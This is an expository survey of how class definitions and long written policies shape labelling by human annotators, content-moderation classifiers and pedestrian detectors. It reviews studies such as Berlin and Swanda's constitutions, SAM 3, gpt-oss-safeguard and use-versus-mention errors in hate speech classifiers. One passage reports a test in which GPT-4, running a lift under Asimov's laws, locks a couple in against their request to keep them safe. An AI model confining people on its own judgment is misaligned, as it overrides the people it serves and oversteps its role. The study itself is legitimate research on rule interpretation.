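Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, think that definitions of this length leave every reader to fill the gaps from memory or habit. They work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells systems that detect harmful content, so they have a commercial interest in their proposed method. For each harm category they write a document they call a constitution, and the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. They made it by merging a public description, the labelling team's workbook of past rulings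 and a prompt from the company's software. These sources contradicted each other, for instance on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, and the team had to debate each contradiction and record a decision.

Under the finished document, a conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. If any of these is missing or doubtful, the labeller should not flag the conversation.

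Every category has two labels, each applied to the whole conversation: intent, which means that someone is trying to cause or obtain harm, and content, which means that harmful material appears. A conversation in which a user asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker gets the intent label even if the chatbot refuses. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread where people are organising abuse of a real person, the conversation may get the content label but not the intent label. A company that runs a public chatbot might want to block only harmful content, while an employer might want to know who keeps asking for it. If the two labels were combined into one, neither could separate these cases later.

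Perception labellers could borrow this idea for the woman astride her bicycle, recording separately that she is on a bicycle and that she has a foot on the ground. Engineers using the data could then combine the two facts in whatever way suits their system. DARS already does something similar with its extra label for wheelchairs.

Berlin and Swanda find gaps in a document by having language models from different vendors label the same conversations. Where the models disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. An early version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels based on that version missed 65% of the harassment in a test set, including 17 requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. After several rounds of changes to the document,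 the labels still missed 48%.

### What the longer definitions changed

Berlin and Swanda ran one set of experiments on 392 items from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. They first had one model, GPT-5.4, apply six definitions of each category: four published by other organisations, their own one-paragraph definition and their full document. For non-violent crime, the labels from any two sources, including human labellers, differed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. The published definitions leave it unclear whether the category includes things like copyright infringement.

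For hate speech, the sources differed on only 3 to 20 items per 1,000, even though the category depends heavily on social judgment. HarmBench has no hate speech section, so most of its items were probably easy to rule out. A category that ranges from piracy to drug manufacture also has more boundaries to dispute than hate speech does.

Human labellers and three models (GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1) read the same full documents and gave intent labels. For non-violent crime, three human labellers disagreed with one another on 301.0 of every 1,000 conversations, and the three models did so on 84.2. The gap was much smaller for hate speech (23.0 against 13.5) and harassment (43.4 against 37.9).

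Much of the large gap may come from one rule. The document on non-violent crime lists piracy, but three of the four people who labelled the data did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. The human rate of 301.0 per 1,000 corresponds to 118 conversations out of 392. If the person who did flag piracy was among the three in the comparison, these cases account for most of the 118, and a short reminder of the rule might have prevented them.

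Some labellers also wrongly treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so they did not count a request filed under financial harm as a non-violent crime. Some flagged death threats with no identifiable victim, which the harassment document excludes. Berlin and Swanda attribute such errors to the difficulty of remembering a long document. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no group of people labelled the same conversations from the short paragraph.

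They also ran experiments on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category they took 200 conversations that their system had flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that looked harmless, then weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful conversations are in ordinary traffic. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once from the paragraph and once from the full document. The table shows some of the results as disagreements with Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations.

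| Model and label | Paragraph | Full document | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 | 57 times |
| GPT-5.4, harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 | 31 times |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, harassment, intent | 40.4 | 5.9 | 7 times |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, non-violent crime, intent | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 times |
| Gemini 3.1, hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 times |

The paper's headline gives a 57-fold reduction in disagreement, the largest in 30 comparisons; the smallest is about 1.5-fold. Disagreement fell in all 30, which is good evidence that the longer documents made the models more consistent with each other, though not necessarily correct.

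Some of the improvement probably comes from narrowing the category rather than clarifying it. Berlin and Swanda credit the documents' explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility aimed at an AI. Each exclusion makes a group of doubtful cases clearly negative. Under the full document, harassment cases numbered as few as 16 in some samples, and models that label nearly everything negative will nearly always agree with each other.

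### Giving the long guide to a model

In both fields, the rules in a labelling guide never cover everything, and adding more of them causes mistakes. Even the long document on hate speech has gaps. It covers the glorification of hatred but not the denial of genocide, so no rule covered a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated.

Berlin and Swanda propose to deal with the mistakes by having a model read the whole guide for every conversation. This seems to work fairly well with the strongest models, which rarely skip a rule, but weaker models still skip some. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Nano had flagged too much, typically because it reacted to harmful words and did not apply the exclusions that followed. The human labellers who flagged threats without a victim made much the same error. Berlin and Swanda accept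 that even the best current models may fail to follow some documents as the lists of exceptions grow.

Remembering every rule also doesn't resolve conflicts between them. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 still produced 191 disagreements on WildChat when given the full documents. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model had cited a real provision, but a different one. For example, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational material. Any two rules might conflict, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the guide. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and 100 rules make 4,950.

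Berlin and Swanda consider it too much work to find and settle these conflicts by checking every interaction by hand, so an AI agent drafts the changes and a person reviews them. A minority of the agent's suggestions contradicted earlier rulings or unrelated sections, and the reviewer had to catch them. The reviewer, rather than the labellers, therefore now has to know the whole guide. This is probably an improvement, since a company can train one reviewer more thoroughly than a hundred labellers, but a mistake by the reviewer affects every label made under the new version.

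The burden returns in another form if a company uses the model's labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier, which is one of the uses Berlin and Swanda have in mind. The smaller classifier isn't given the 300 lines, so it has to infer the rules from examples. It will have the most trouble with exceptions that are rare in the data, as the detector did with the 20 stopped cyclists.

Berlin and Swanda tested only content moderation, and their method would help a perception team less when the image itself is hard to interpret. A model could have all 140 pages of a driving guide in its context while it labelled each image. If a parked car hid a cyclist's feet, the model would apply the guide's default more reliably than a tired labeller, but it would still mislabel the cyclist whenever the default was wrong.

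## Definitions the classifier reads as text

A company can give a classifier the class definition each time it runs, instead of turning the definition into thousands of labels. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever the user names in a phrase or marks in an example image. A policy-conditioned classifier receives a written policy with each message and labels the message accordingly. The company can then change the class by editing the prompt, without relabelling or retraining. But a detector can take in far less of a definition than a policy-conditioned classifier can, and either model may misinterpret it.

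### Prompting a detector with a phrase

SAM 3, a model from Meta, finds and outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, restrict the phrase to a noun with optional modifiers. The model accepts at most 32 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), so few labelling guides could fit even their entry for "pedestrian". It handles an image in several steps:

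1. One network encodes the image as numbers and another encodes the phrase.
2. A fusion stage combines them, so that the features of the image now depend on the phrase.
3. Two hundred learned slots each propose a box and a score for how well its contents match the phrase.
4. A separate slot, the presence token, estimates the probability that the thing named appears anywhere in the image.
5. The model multiplies each box's score by the presence estimate.

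Suppose the phrase is "pedestrian" and a box around a postbox in fog scores 0.9, assuming the picture contains a pedestrian. If the presence token gives only a 0.3 chance that it does, the final score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, below the threshold of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use in their tests. They separated the two estimates because the whole scene helps show whether an object is present, while placing a box depends on local detail.

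The presence token raised the main score only from 50.7 to 52.2 out of 100. Hard negatives, phrases for plausible things that are not in the image, helped much more. Training with 30 of them per image raised the correlation between predicted and actual presence from 0.44 to 0.68. The model apparently learns where a phrase stops applying largely from near misses, which dictionary definitions seldom list.

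A user can also draw a box around an object and mark it as a positive or negative example. A positive box around one dog makes the model search for all the dogs, and a negative box around a false detection suppresses similar objects. In a simulation, three such boxes raised the score by 21.6 points over the phrase alone, and the gains levelled off after four.

An engineer who did not want to count the woman astride her bicycle as a pedestrian could type "pedestrian" and draw a negative box around her. The box acts as a crude exception, but it doesn't indicate whether the reason is her bicycle, her posture or the red light behind her, and it can't express a condition such as "unless both feet are on the ground". The boxes also have to match the phrase. Carion and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour is undefined if someone types "fish" and then marks only a tail.

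Even a single noun, such as "mouse", can have two readings. When Carion and colleagues trained the model without allowing for this, it tended to output both readings at once, each with about 50% confidence. They then trained two versions of the scoring component side by side and, for each example, updated only the version whose output was closer to the label. Each version came to specialise in one reading, and a further component learned to choose between them. This reduced overlapping detections by 15%. The model can still choose the wrong reading, in which case the user has to correct it with boxes or a better phrase.

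### Whether written instructions help a detector

The guides that human labellers use contain much more than class names. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) uses nuImages, a driving dataset whose guide defines each class in words and pictures. Some of these definitions would differ from what a model learns from pictures on the web. For example, labellers must mark a truck's cab and trailer as separate objects, and must include the rider in the box around a bicycle.

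Madan and colleagues took synonyms for the class names from the guide and added them to the prompts. They measured the effect with mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over the classes, so that a perfect detector scores 100. One detector, Detic, improved from 14.40 to 14.92, and another, GLIP, from 17.01 to 17.15. These gains are tiny, but Madan and colleagues point out that they used only nouns as text, so the experiment did not test whether a detector could follow a full definition.

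Adding example images to the text prompt helped more. A version of GLIP that accepts both kinds of prompt scored 17.01 with text alone, 14.07 with example images alone and 21.42 with both. Adding GPT-4o's descriptions of the example images to the prompt raised the overall score only to about 22, but it raised the score for "pushable-pullable" objects, such as carts, from 3.6 to 15.3. The descriptions may have helped so much with this class because few people would guess what its name covers.

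Whoever picks the example pictures also helps define the class. When Detic was retrained on five examples per class, its score for strollers was 13.1 with a random set and 18.5 with the best set found, in which the strollers were larger and less obstructed.

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, tested full written instructions on 100 datasets, ranging from medical scans to sport. They chose classes whose names don't make clear what they contain, such as "block" and "set" in volleyball. Among general-purpose models that accept images and text, replacing class names with instructions raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 5.4 to 7.4 mAP but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.3 to 6.1. When Gemini also received example images, it scored 9.2 with or without the instructions.

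Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to detect objects from rigidly formatted prompts, so the extra text interfered. The instructions may also have been weak. GPT-4o drafted them, often ignoring the example pictures and paraphrasing the class name, and people then corrected the drafts. A guide that labellers and engineers had debated for months might have helped more.

Training on labels worked far better than either kind of prompt. GroundingDINO, a specialised open-vocabulary detector, scored 15.7 when prompted with the class names and 33.3 after training on ten labelled examples per class. Small conventional detectors trained on all the labels scored about 55.

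### A policy as a prompt

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Developers can download and run both. The model receives a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a label. Developers can set how much it reasons.

A policy might prohibit slurs that attack a person or group but allow a writer to quote one to report or condemn abuse. For the message about the man on the bus, the model can identify that a slur appears, that the writer is quoting someone else and that he calls it vile, and apply the exception. A detector's prompt has no room for that exception. A policy can also include tests for doubtful cases, an order of precedence for its rules, and worked examples of both allowed and prohibited messages.

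OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with the gpt-oss models they are based on, with GPT-5, and with Safety Reasoner, a similar classifier that OpenAI uses internally. The table gives F1 scores for two public collections of labelled text. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

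| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

To measure accuracy, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted its output as correct only if it matched the correct label under every policy. Even a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would pass this test only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't convert the 46.3% into an accuracy per policy. The comparison between models is more informative, because it shows that training the 120b model to apply policies raised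 its result by almost 14 percentage points.

The advantage is much smaller on the public datasets. The prompt for ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, was short and written by hand, so that result provides little evidence about long policies.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reads the policy as text, though it gives no figures. It suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. This matches Roboflow100-VL, where training on labels beat prompting by a wide margin. Labels can convey habits of judgment that nobody has managed to write down. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain made-up material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A moderator who reads the reasoning to find out why a post was flagged may therefore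 get a wrong account of the rule.

### Tests with longer policies

Real social media policies can be very long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports word counts of 3,014 for Bluesky's policy, 9,412 for X's, 10,643 for TikTok's and 26,298 for Meta's.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply policies with many interacting rules. It contains 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, with three policies for each. The simplest policy has independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn acceptable conduct into a violation. The hardest expresses the same kinds of rule in invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it already associates with words like "harassment". The model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks,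 about six on average.

| Policy | Average number of rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| In invented terms | 33.0 | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

When the policy contained exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never produced the exact list. Its accuracy recovered to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context. The model could therefore apply many of the rules but failed to account for how they interacted. Asking about each rule separately takes nearly 29 queries per conversation, which is expensive for a platform with millions of posts.

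The test is stricter than most moderation needs to be. A platform that only has to decide whether to remove a post can decide correctly even if it finds just five of the six rules the post breaks. Language models wrote the test's conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models set the correct answers, although experts agreed with over 90% of the answers they checked. Models released since June 2026 may well score higher.

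A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though other details ruled it out. The smallest model in Berlin and Swanda's experiments tended instead not to apply exclusions. A policy writer therefore has to test the particular model before correcting for a bias towards or against exceptions.

Majumdar and colleagues used real Bluesky posts, which two of the researchers labelled by hand under the platform's categories. They gave general-purpose models either the short category descriptions alone or the descriptions with further parts of the policy. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. The benefit was much clearer than the one Robicheaux and colleagues found for detectors, but the moderation models only had to label whole posts, not locate anything in their pictures.

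The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. Only 27 of those posts were harmful. Gemini found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others, so finding one more would raise its F1 by about 0.02. The ranking of models with similar scores is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.22 is large.

Examples can replace most of the rules. With ten typical past decisions for each category, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy. The open-weight model Gemma 4 also did nearly as well with examples, but it ran about 6.5 times slower because it had to process their pictures. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that retrieves relevant past cases from a library and chooses the label by a vote among them. Moderators change the policy by editing the library. The cases serve much the same purpose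 as positive and negative boxes in SAM 3, and it is similarly unclear which feature of a case determined its label.

Specialised safety classifiers did worse than general models in the Bluesky test. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harm categories, had an F1 of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, which was trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its general counterpart. Both classifiers were built for conversations with chatbots, so social network posts were unfamiliar material, but even a classifier trained to accept different policies may not apply a new one correctly.

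Newer classifiers are getting faster and smaller. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that judges whether an AI agent has broken any of a list of rules supplied by the user. It was right in 89.3% of cases on one benchmark and 71.8% on another. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that works from an editable tree of policies and reached 93.7% accuracy with an average delay of 58 milliseconds. These accuracy figures are for yes-or-no verdicts, which are much easier to get right than the exact lists in SafePyramid.

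### A page-long definition of "pedestrian"

A perception team might want to write a page of definitions for its detector, as a policy team does for its classifier. The page could contain the one-foot rule, a ruling on wheelchairs, a default for hidden legs, and an order of priority for the rules. SAM 3 can't use such a page on its own, but Carion and colleagues connect SAM 3 to a language model that also accepts images. The language model turns a complicated request into simple noun phrases, sends them to SAM 3, inspects the outlines it returns, and tries again until they fit the request.

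With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, this combination scored 74.0 on a benchmark of requests that require some reasoning, compared with 61.3 for the best earlier system. The score measures how far the outlines overlap with the correct ones. For the woman astride her bicycle, SAM 3 could find every "person" and "bicycle", and the language model could then check each person's feet against the labelling guide. This seems promising, because the language model would only have to classify what SAM 3 had already found. But the benchmark's requests are far shorter than a labelling guide, and the score doesn't show how well the system would handle a page of rules with exceptions.

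Time is a harder limit to overcome in a moving car. SAM 3 alone takes 30 milliseconds per image on a powerful data-centre processor. Gemma 4 took more than a second per Bluesky post with the full policy, or about 49 posts a minute. SMIRK has under four seconds before a collision, which is too short for several rounds of such processing. The classifier in *Jev-Guard* takes 58 milliseconds, which suggests that applying a written policy need not be slow, but that classifier doesn't have to search a street scene for small figures.

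An editable definition would also complicate the safety case. If an engineer added a sentence about skateboards, the detector might also classify kick scooters differently, and earlier test results would no longer apply to the system on the road. A carmaker would have to repeat the tests after every edit. Platforms should test their edits too, but they can usually restore a post removed because of a bad edit.

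For now, a page-long definition is probably more useful for labelling training images, where a delay of a few seconds hardly matters. Engineers could then train a fast detector on the labels, though it might still miss the rare exceptions.

### Models that interpret the same rule differently

When people label examples using a guide, a team can at least ask them how they understood it. A policy-conditioned classifier interprets the written definitions each time it runs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, calls this reliance on natural-language definitions a structural vulnerability.

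He and colleagues use Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to illustrate how the wording of a rule can support opposite decisions. The laws forbid a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under these laws and that a passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. It later let them out on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

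To measure how often this happens, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its chatbot Claude. Five open-weight models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, the figure was over 85%. One of these requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so much of the disagreement was probably about whether a reply on, say, spreadsheets breaks the rule by not mentioning equality.

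He and colleagues drew instructions for interpreting a rule from 12 legal strategies, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. They tested these on the five most disputed rules. Giving no strategy produced the most disagreement, or nearly the most, for every rule. The best strategy varied by rule, and only a few strategies helped with a rule about desiring humanity's benefit.

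To reword rules, the researchers simulated 12 readers by prompting a single judge model with each of the 12 strategies in turn. They measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of readers who give each answer. Entropy is about 0.41 if one of the 12 dissents and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. Another model proposed rewordings, and the researchers looked for those with low entropy. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

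Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when a rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty was changed to say that it must not "promote or condone" them. The new wording settles the case of the spreadsheet, which plainly doesn't promote torture. It also weakens the rule, since a neutral answer about whether torture is justified would break the original but perhaps not the revision. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

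Majumdar and colleagues found a similar problem with Bluesky's policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label, but when they differed, they tended to cite different rules. Gemma labeled a crude post insulting Christ and the reader "intolerance" for attacking Christian feeling, while Qwen labeled it "rude" for its language. In other cases, Gemma labeled a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labeled it safe, citing an exception.

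Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute. Their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the disputes between "rude" and "safe", they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. Rewording the policy could make the models agree, but someone at the platform would first have to decide which model was right.

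Until then, choosing a model also means choosing a policy. If a platform switched from Gemma 4 to Qwen 3.5 without changing its rules, some posts previously labeled "rude" would lose that label.

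## Mannequins, reflections, quotations and fiction

A shop mannequin has the arms, legs, head and standing posture that Salay and Czarnecki proposed as a sufficient condition for a pedestrian, but it is made of plastic. The man who reported the abuse of a schoolboy on the bus quoted a word that mostly occurs in hate speech, but he did so to condemn it. The mannequin and the message have the surface features of a class without belonging to it. A model that learns from labelled examples easily gets such cases wrong, because it has mostly surface features to learn from.

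Labellers rarely disagree about what a mannequin is. Deciding how a detector should handle one is harder, and labelling guides differ on this.

### Posters and reflections in driving data

The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes a dataset whose pedestrian labels exclude mannequins, statues, billboards, posters and reflections of people, according to the labelling rules reprinted in *InsightSeg* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026). For *CityPersons* (2017), labellers searched each image for such "fake humans" and marked them as ignore regions, where reporting a person does not affect a detector's score. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people through video, includes reflections, photographs, dolls and mannequins among its "distractors". *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) puts posters and reflections in a separate class.

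Suppose a woman walks past a shop whose window shows her reflection and a poster of two models, and a detector reports four pedestrians.

| Dataset | Label for the reflection and poster | Effect on the detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | None | Three false positives, so precision is 0.25 |
| *CityPersons* | Ignore region | The three extra detections don't count, so precision is 1 |
| *MOTChallenge* | Distractor | The three extra detections don't count |
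| *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* | Separate class | Three objects found but given the wrong class, if the detector has a class for depictions |

The same output is therefore poor under one guide and perfect under another, although everyone agrees there is one woman on the pavement. Leaving something out of the score also doesn't imply a view about what it is. The distractors in *MOTChallenge* include people who are sitting or lying down, because the benchmark tests the tracking of upright people.

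Waymo's choice demands the most of a detector, which has to learn what distinguishes a poster from a person, such as flatness, a border or a pane of glass in front. But some of these cues are unreliable. Labellers for *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* included real people behind glass, and a detector that had learned to treat anyone in a shop window as a mannequin would miss them. Waymo's labellers also leave out any object they can't identify as a pedestrian from the camera image, so they may well leave out a shop assistant standing still in a dim window display.

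In Peng and colleagues' sample guide for an emergency braking system, labellers must ignore an object seen on a reflective surface if no physical object corresponds to it in the 3D space. According to the guide, reflections create ghost targets and cause false braking. At least a tenth of the images must show glass shopfronts, so that the data includes enough of these cases.

The rule leaves one awkward case, in which a shop window reflects a real woman who is about to step out from behind a van. The reflection does correspond to a physical object, but that object is somewhere else. If labellers ignore the reflection, the detector can't learn to use it as an early warning. If they label it as an ordinary pedestrian, the car may place her inside the shop.

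### Rules that name what to leave out

Labellers may not follow even a clear list of exclusions. Vats, Rathee and Davis (2025) found in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* that Waymo's ground truth often departs from Waymo's own guidelines. In one scene, the outlines follow a rule and then break it a moment later. The researchers had to pick out 101 images whose labels followed the guidelines before they could test whether models followed them too.

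They asked several models to outline the pedestrians, giving them a single word, a condensed version of the rules or the full text. Grounded SAM, which works from short phrases, scored 75.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outlines when given one word and 20.4 when given the full rules. For another model, LISA-7B, precision fell from 85% to 24% while recall rose from 46% to 80%, so it outlined much that it should have left out.

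One possible reason is that a rule against labelling mannequins contains the word "mannequins", and a model that detects whatever its prompt names may detect them. Vats and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model that handles long text better, scored about the same with one word (67.8) as with the full rules (69.0). The researchers' own system reached 80.6 by having one model draw the outlines and another check them against the rules.

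Their 2026 system adds a memory. When the checking model catches a mistake, another model writes a short lesson, for example that reflections in glass storefronts aren't physical pedestrians. The system stores the lesson with a numerical description of the image patch that caused the mistake. If a later image contains a similar patch, the system adds the lesson to the prompt before drawing anything. This raised the final score from 80.6 to 83.5 and cut the average number of correction rounds from 2.66 to 1.01.

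The memory itself can fail to distinguish a picture from the real thing. Vats and colleagues show an image in which a poster of people with bags triggered a lesson about pedestrians who carry bags, because the system matched the patch by its appearance and a pictured bag looks like a real one.

### Dummies that a car must brake for

Testers use dummies in place of real pedestrians to check whether a car will brake. An international standard, ISO 19206-2, sets requirements for these dummies so that a car's sensors respond to them as they would to a person. One example, 4activeSystems' *4activePS-adult*, is a lightweight figure of a man. The manufacturer also sells a heated version for infrared tests at night, because an infrared camera could otherwise distinguish the dummy from a living person by its temperature.

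Peng and colleagues define a pedestrian as "any live person on foot", which excludes a test dummy. A car that recognised the dummy as plastic and drove on would classify it correctly but fail the test. The detector in SMIRK was trained on images from a simulator, none of which show a live person.

The correct label for a human-shaped object therefore depends on what the label is for. If the labels are for counting people in a street, they should exclude both the shop mannequin and the test dummy. For emergency braking, a more useful class might be "a human figure where the car could hit it", which includes the dummy and a mannequin that has fallen off a lorry, but not the mannequin behind glass. Braking for the fallen mannequin risks a rear-end collision, but a human driver would probably brake too, and training a car to drive over anything that looks like a person lying in the road would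 be a mistake.

Training a detector to reject mannequins could also make it worse at finding people. The detector might learn to recognise mannequins by their stillness and their smooth, featureless faces. But a person waiting at the kerb also stands still, and most faces look featureless at 50 metres.

Test sets for safety classifiers also contain imitations of harmful content. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short messages for testing hate speech classifiers. Most of the messages are hateful in form, but the researchers who wrote them didn't mean them, and nobody was attacked. A classifier still has to flag them, because the test is meant to show how it would treat sincere hate speech.

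### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The sentence "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to harmful language in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They count repeating someone else's words as mention, which is what the man did when he wrote down what he heard on the bus.

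Content policies often make exceptions for quotation, counterspeech, reporting and fiction. These exceptions differ in ways that matter to a labeller.

Quoting something doesn't show what the speaker thinks of it. A bigot can quote a politician he admires, and a reporter may repeat a minister's slur without comment because readers need to know what the minister said. Counterspeech, which opposes someone else's harmful speech, need not quote anything. A policy that exempts all quotation would allow the bigot's quotation, but exempting only explicit condemnation would prohibit the reporter's.

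Fiction doesn't fit the distinction well. When the villain of a novel uses a slur, he uses it within the story, but the novelist isn't insulting anyone or discussing the word. A labeller who sees only one page can't tell whether the novelist endorses the villain in the rest of the book.

In role-play, a user and a chatbot both speak in character, usually without a narrator who could comment on what they say. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a bully so he can practise standing up to one. The insults are addressed to a real person, but he asked for them and knows nobody means them. If he instead asks for insults about a named classmate and sends them to her, she receives real abuse, whatever character the chatbot was playing.

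### How often GPT-4 flagged counterspeech

*HateCheck* uses two groups of messages to test whether a classifier can recognise when someone is condemning hatred. In one group the speaker quotes a hateful sentence to denounce it, and in the other the speaker refers to it directly without quotation marks. Two research classifiers and Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, labelled most of these messages as hateful.

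Gligorić and colleagues later tried the same thing with language models, using replies people wrote to counter hateful or false statements. In one pair, the original statement describes feminism as a divisive force in society. The reply repeats the phrase to explain that people come to believe it when they have read only feminism's critics. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the reply and the original averaged 3.44 words.

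In separate tasks, the models decided whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language, and whether it was hate speech or, for the false statements, misinformation. The table shows how often GPT-4, the best model overall, made each kind of error.

| GPT-4's error | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Took a mention for a use | 20.00% | 23.44% |
| Took a use for a mention | 4.44% | 3.89% |
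| Flagged counterspeech as harmful | 8.89% | 10.21% |
| Missed the original harmful statement | 20.00% | 8.02% |

GPT-4 mistook mention for use more often than it flagged counterspeech, so it must sometimes have misread a reply and still judged it harmless. But the two errors tend to occur together. Across both subjects, GPT-4 flagged 15.78% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use and 4.54% of those it had read correctly. This doesn't prove that one error causes the other, since a confusing sentence might cause both.

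GPT-4 flagged replies with quotation marks more often than replies without them. For misinformation, the rates were 25% and about 10%. For hate speech, they were 28.57% and 7.23%, but these percentages correspond to two replies out of seven and six out of 83, which is very little evidence. Gligorić and colleagues had expected the difference because people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially severe. The extra flags may therefore have been caused by the severity of the words rather than the quotation marks.

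The tone of a reply seems to matter too. Replies to misinformation that used words like "lies" and "fake news" were less likely to be wrongly flagged than polite corrections that explained how an mRNA vaccine works. Errors also varied by the group under discussion. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.15% of counterspeech about hatred of Jews, 4.83% for Muslims and 1.18% for women. A platform would want to keep users who patiently correct antisemitic claims, and the harm of removing their replies is also a factor when a company sets its threshold.

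The researchers then changed the prompt to define use and mention, explain that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and give examples. They also had GPT-4 decide whether a text used or mentioned hateful language before labeling it. The share of counterspeech that GPT-4 flagged as hateful fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, and the share of hateful statements it caught fell from 80.00% to 77.61%. For 1,000 texts of each kind, that would mean 73 fewer wrong flags and 24 more missed hateful statements.

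Gligorić and colleagues assume that counterspeech is never harmful, though they acknowledge that people can use it to harass opponents and that speakers disagree about whether mentioning certain slurs is ever acceptable. They also didn't ask people to rate the texts, so the study doesn't show how often human moderators would make the same mistakes.

### Newer models and an older dispute about satire

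GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest. Changing the prompt already removed most of its wrong flags, and companies can now give a classifier a long policy that includes an exception for quotation, with examples. Recognising quotation is probably no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models.

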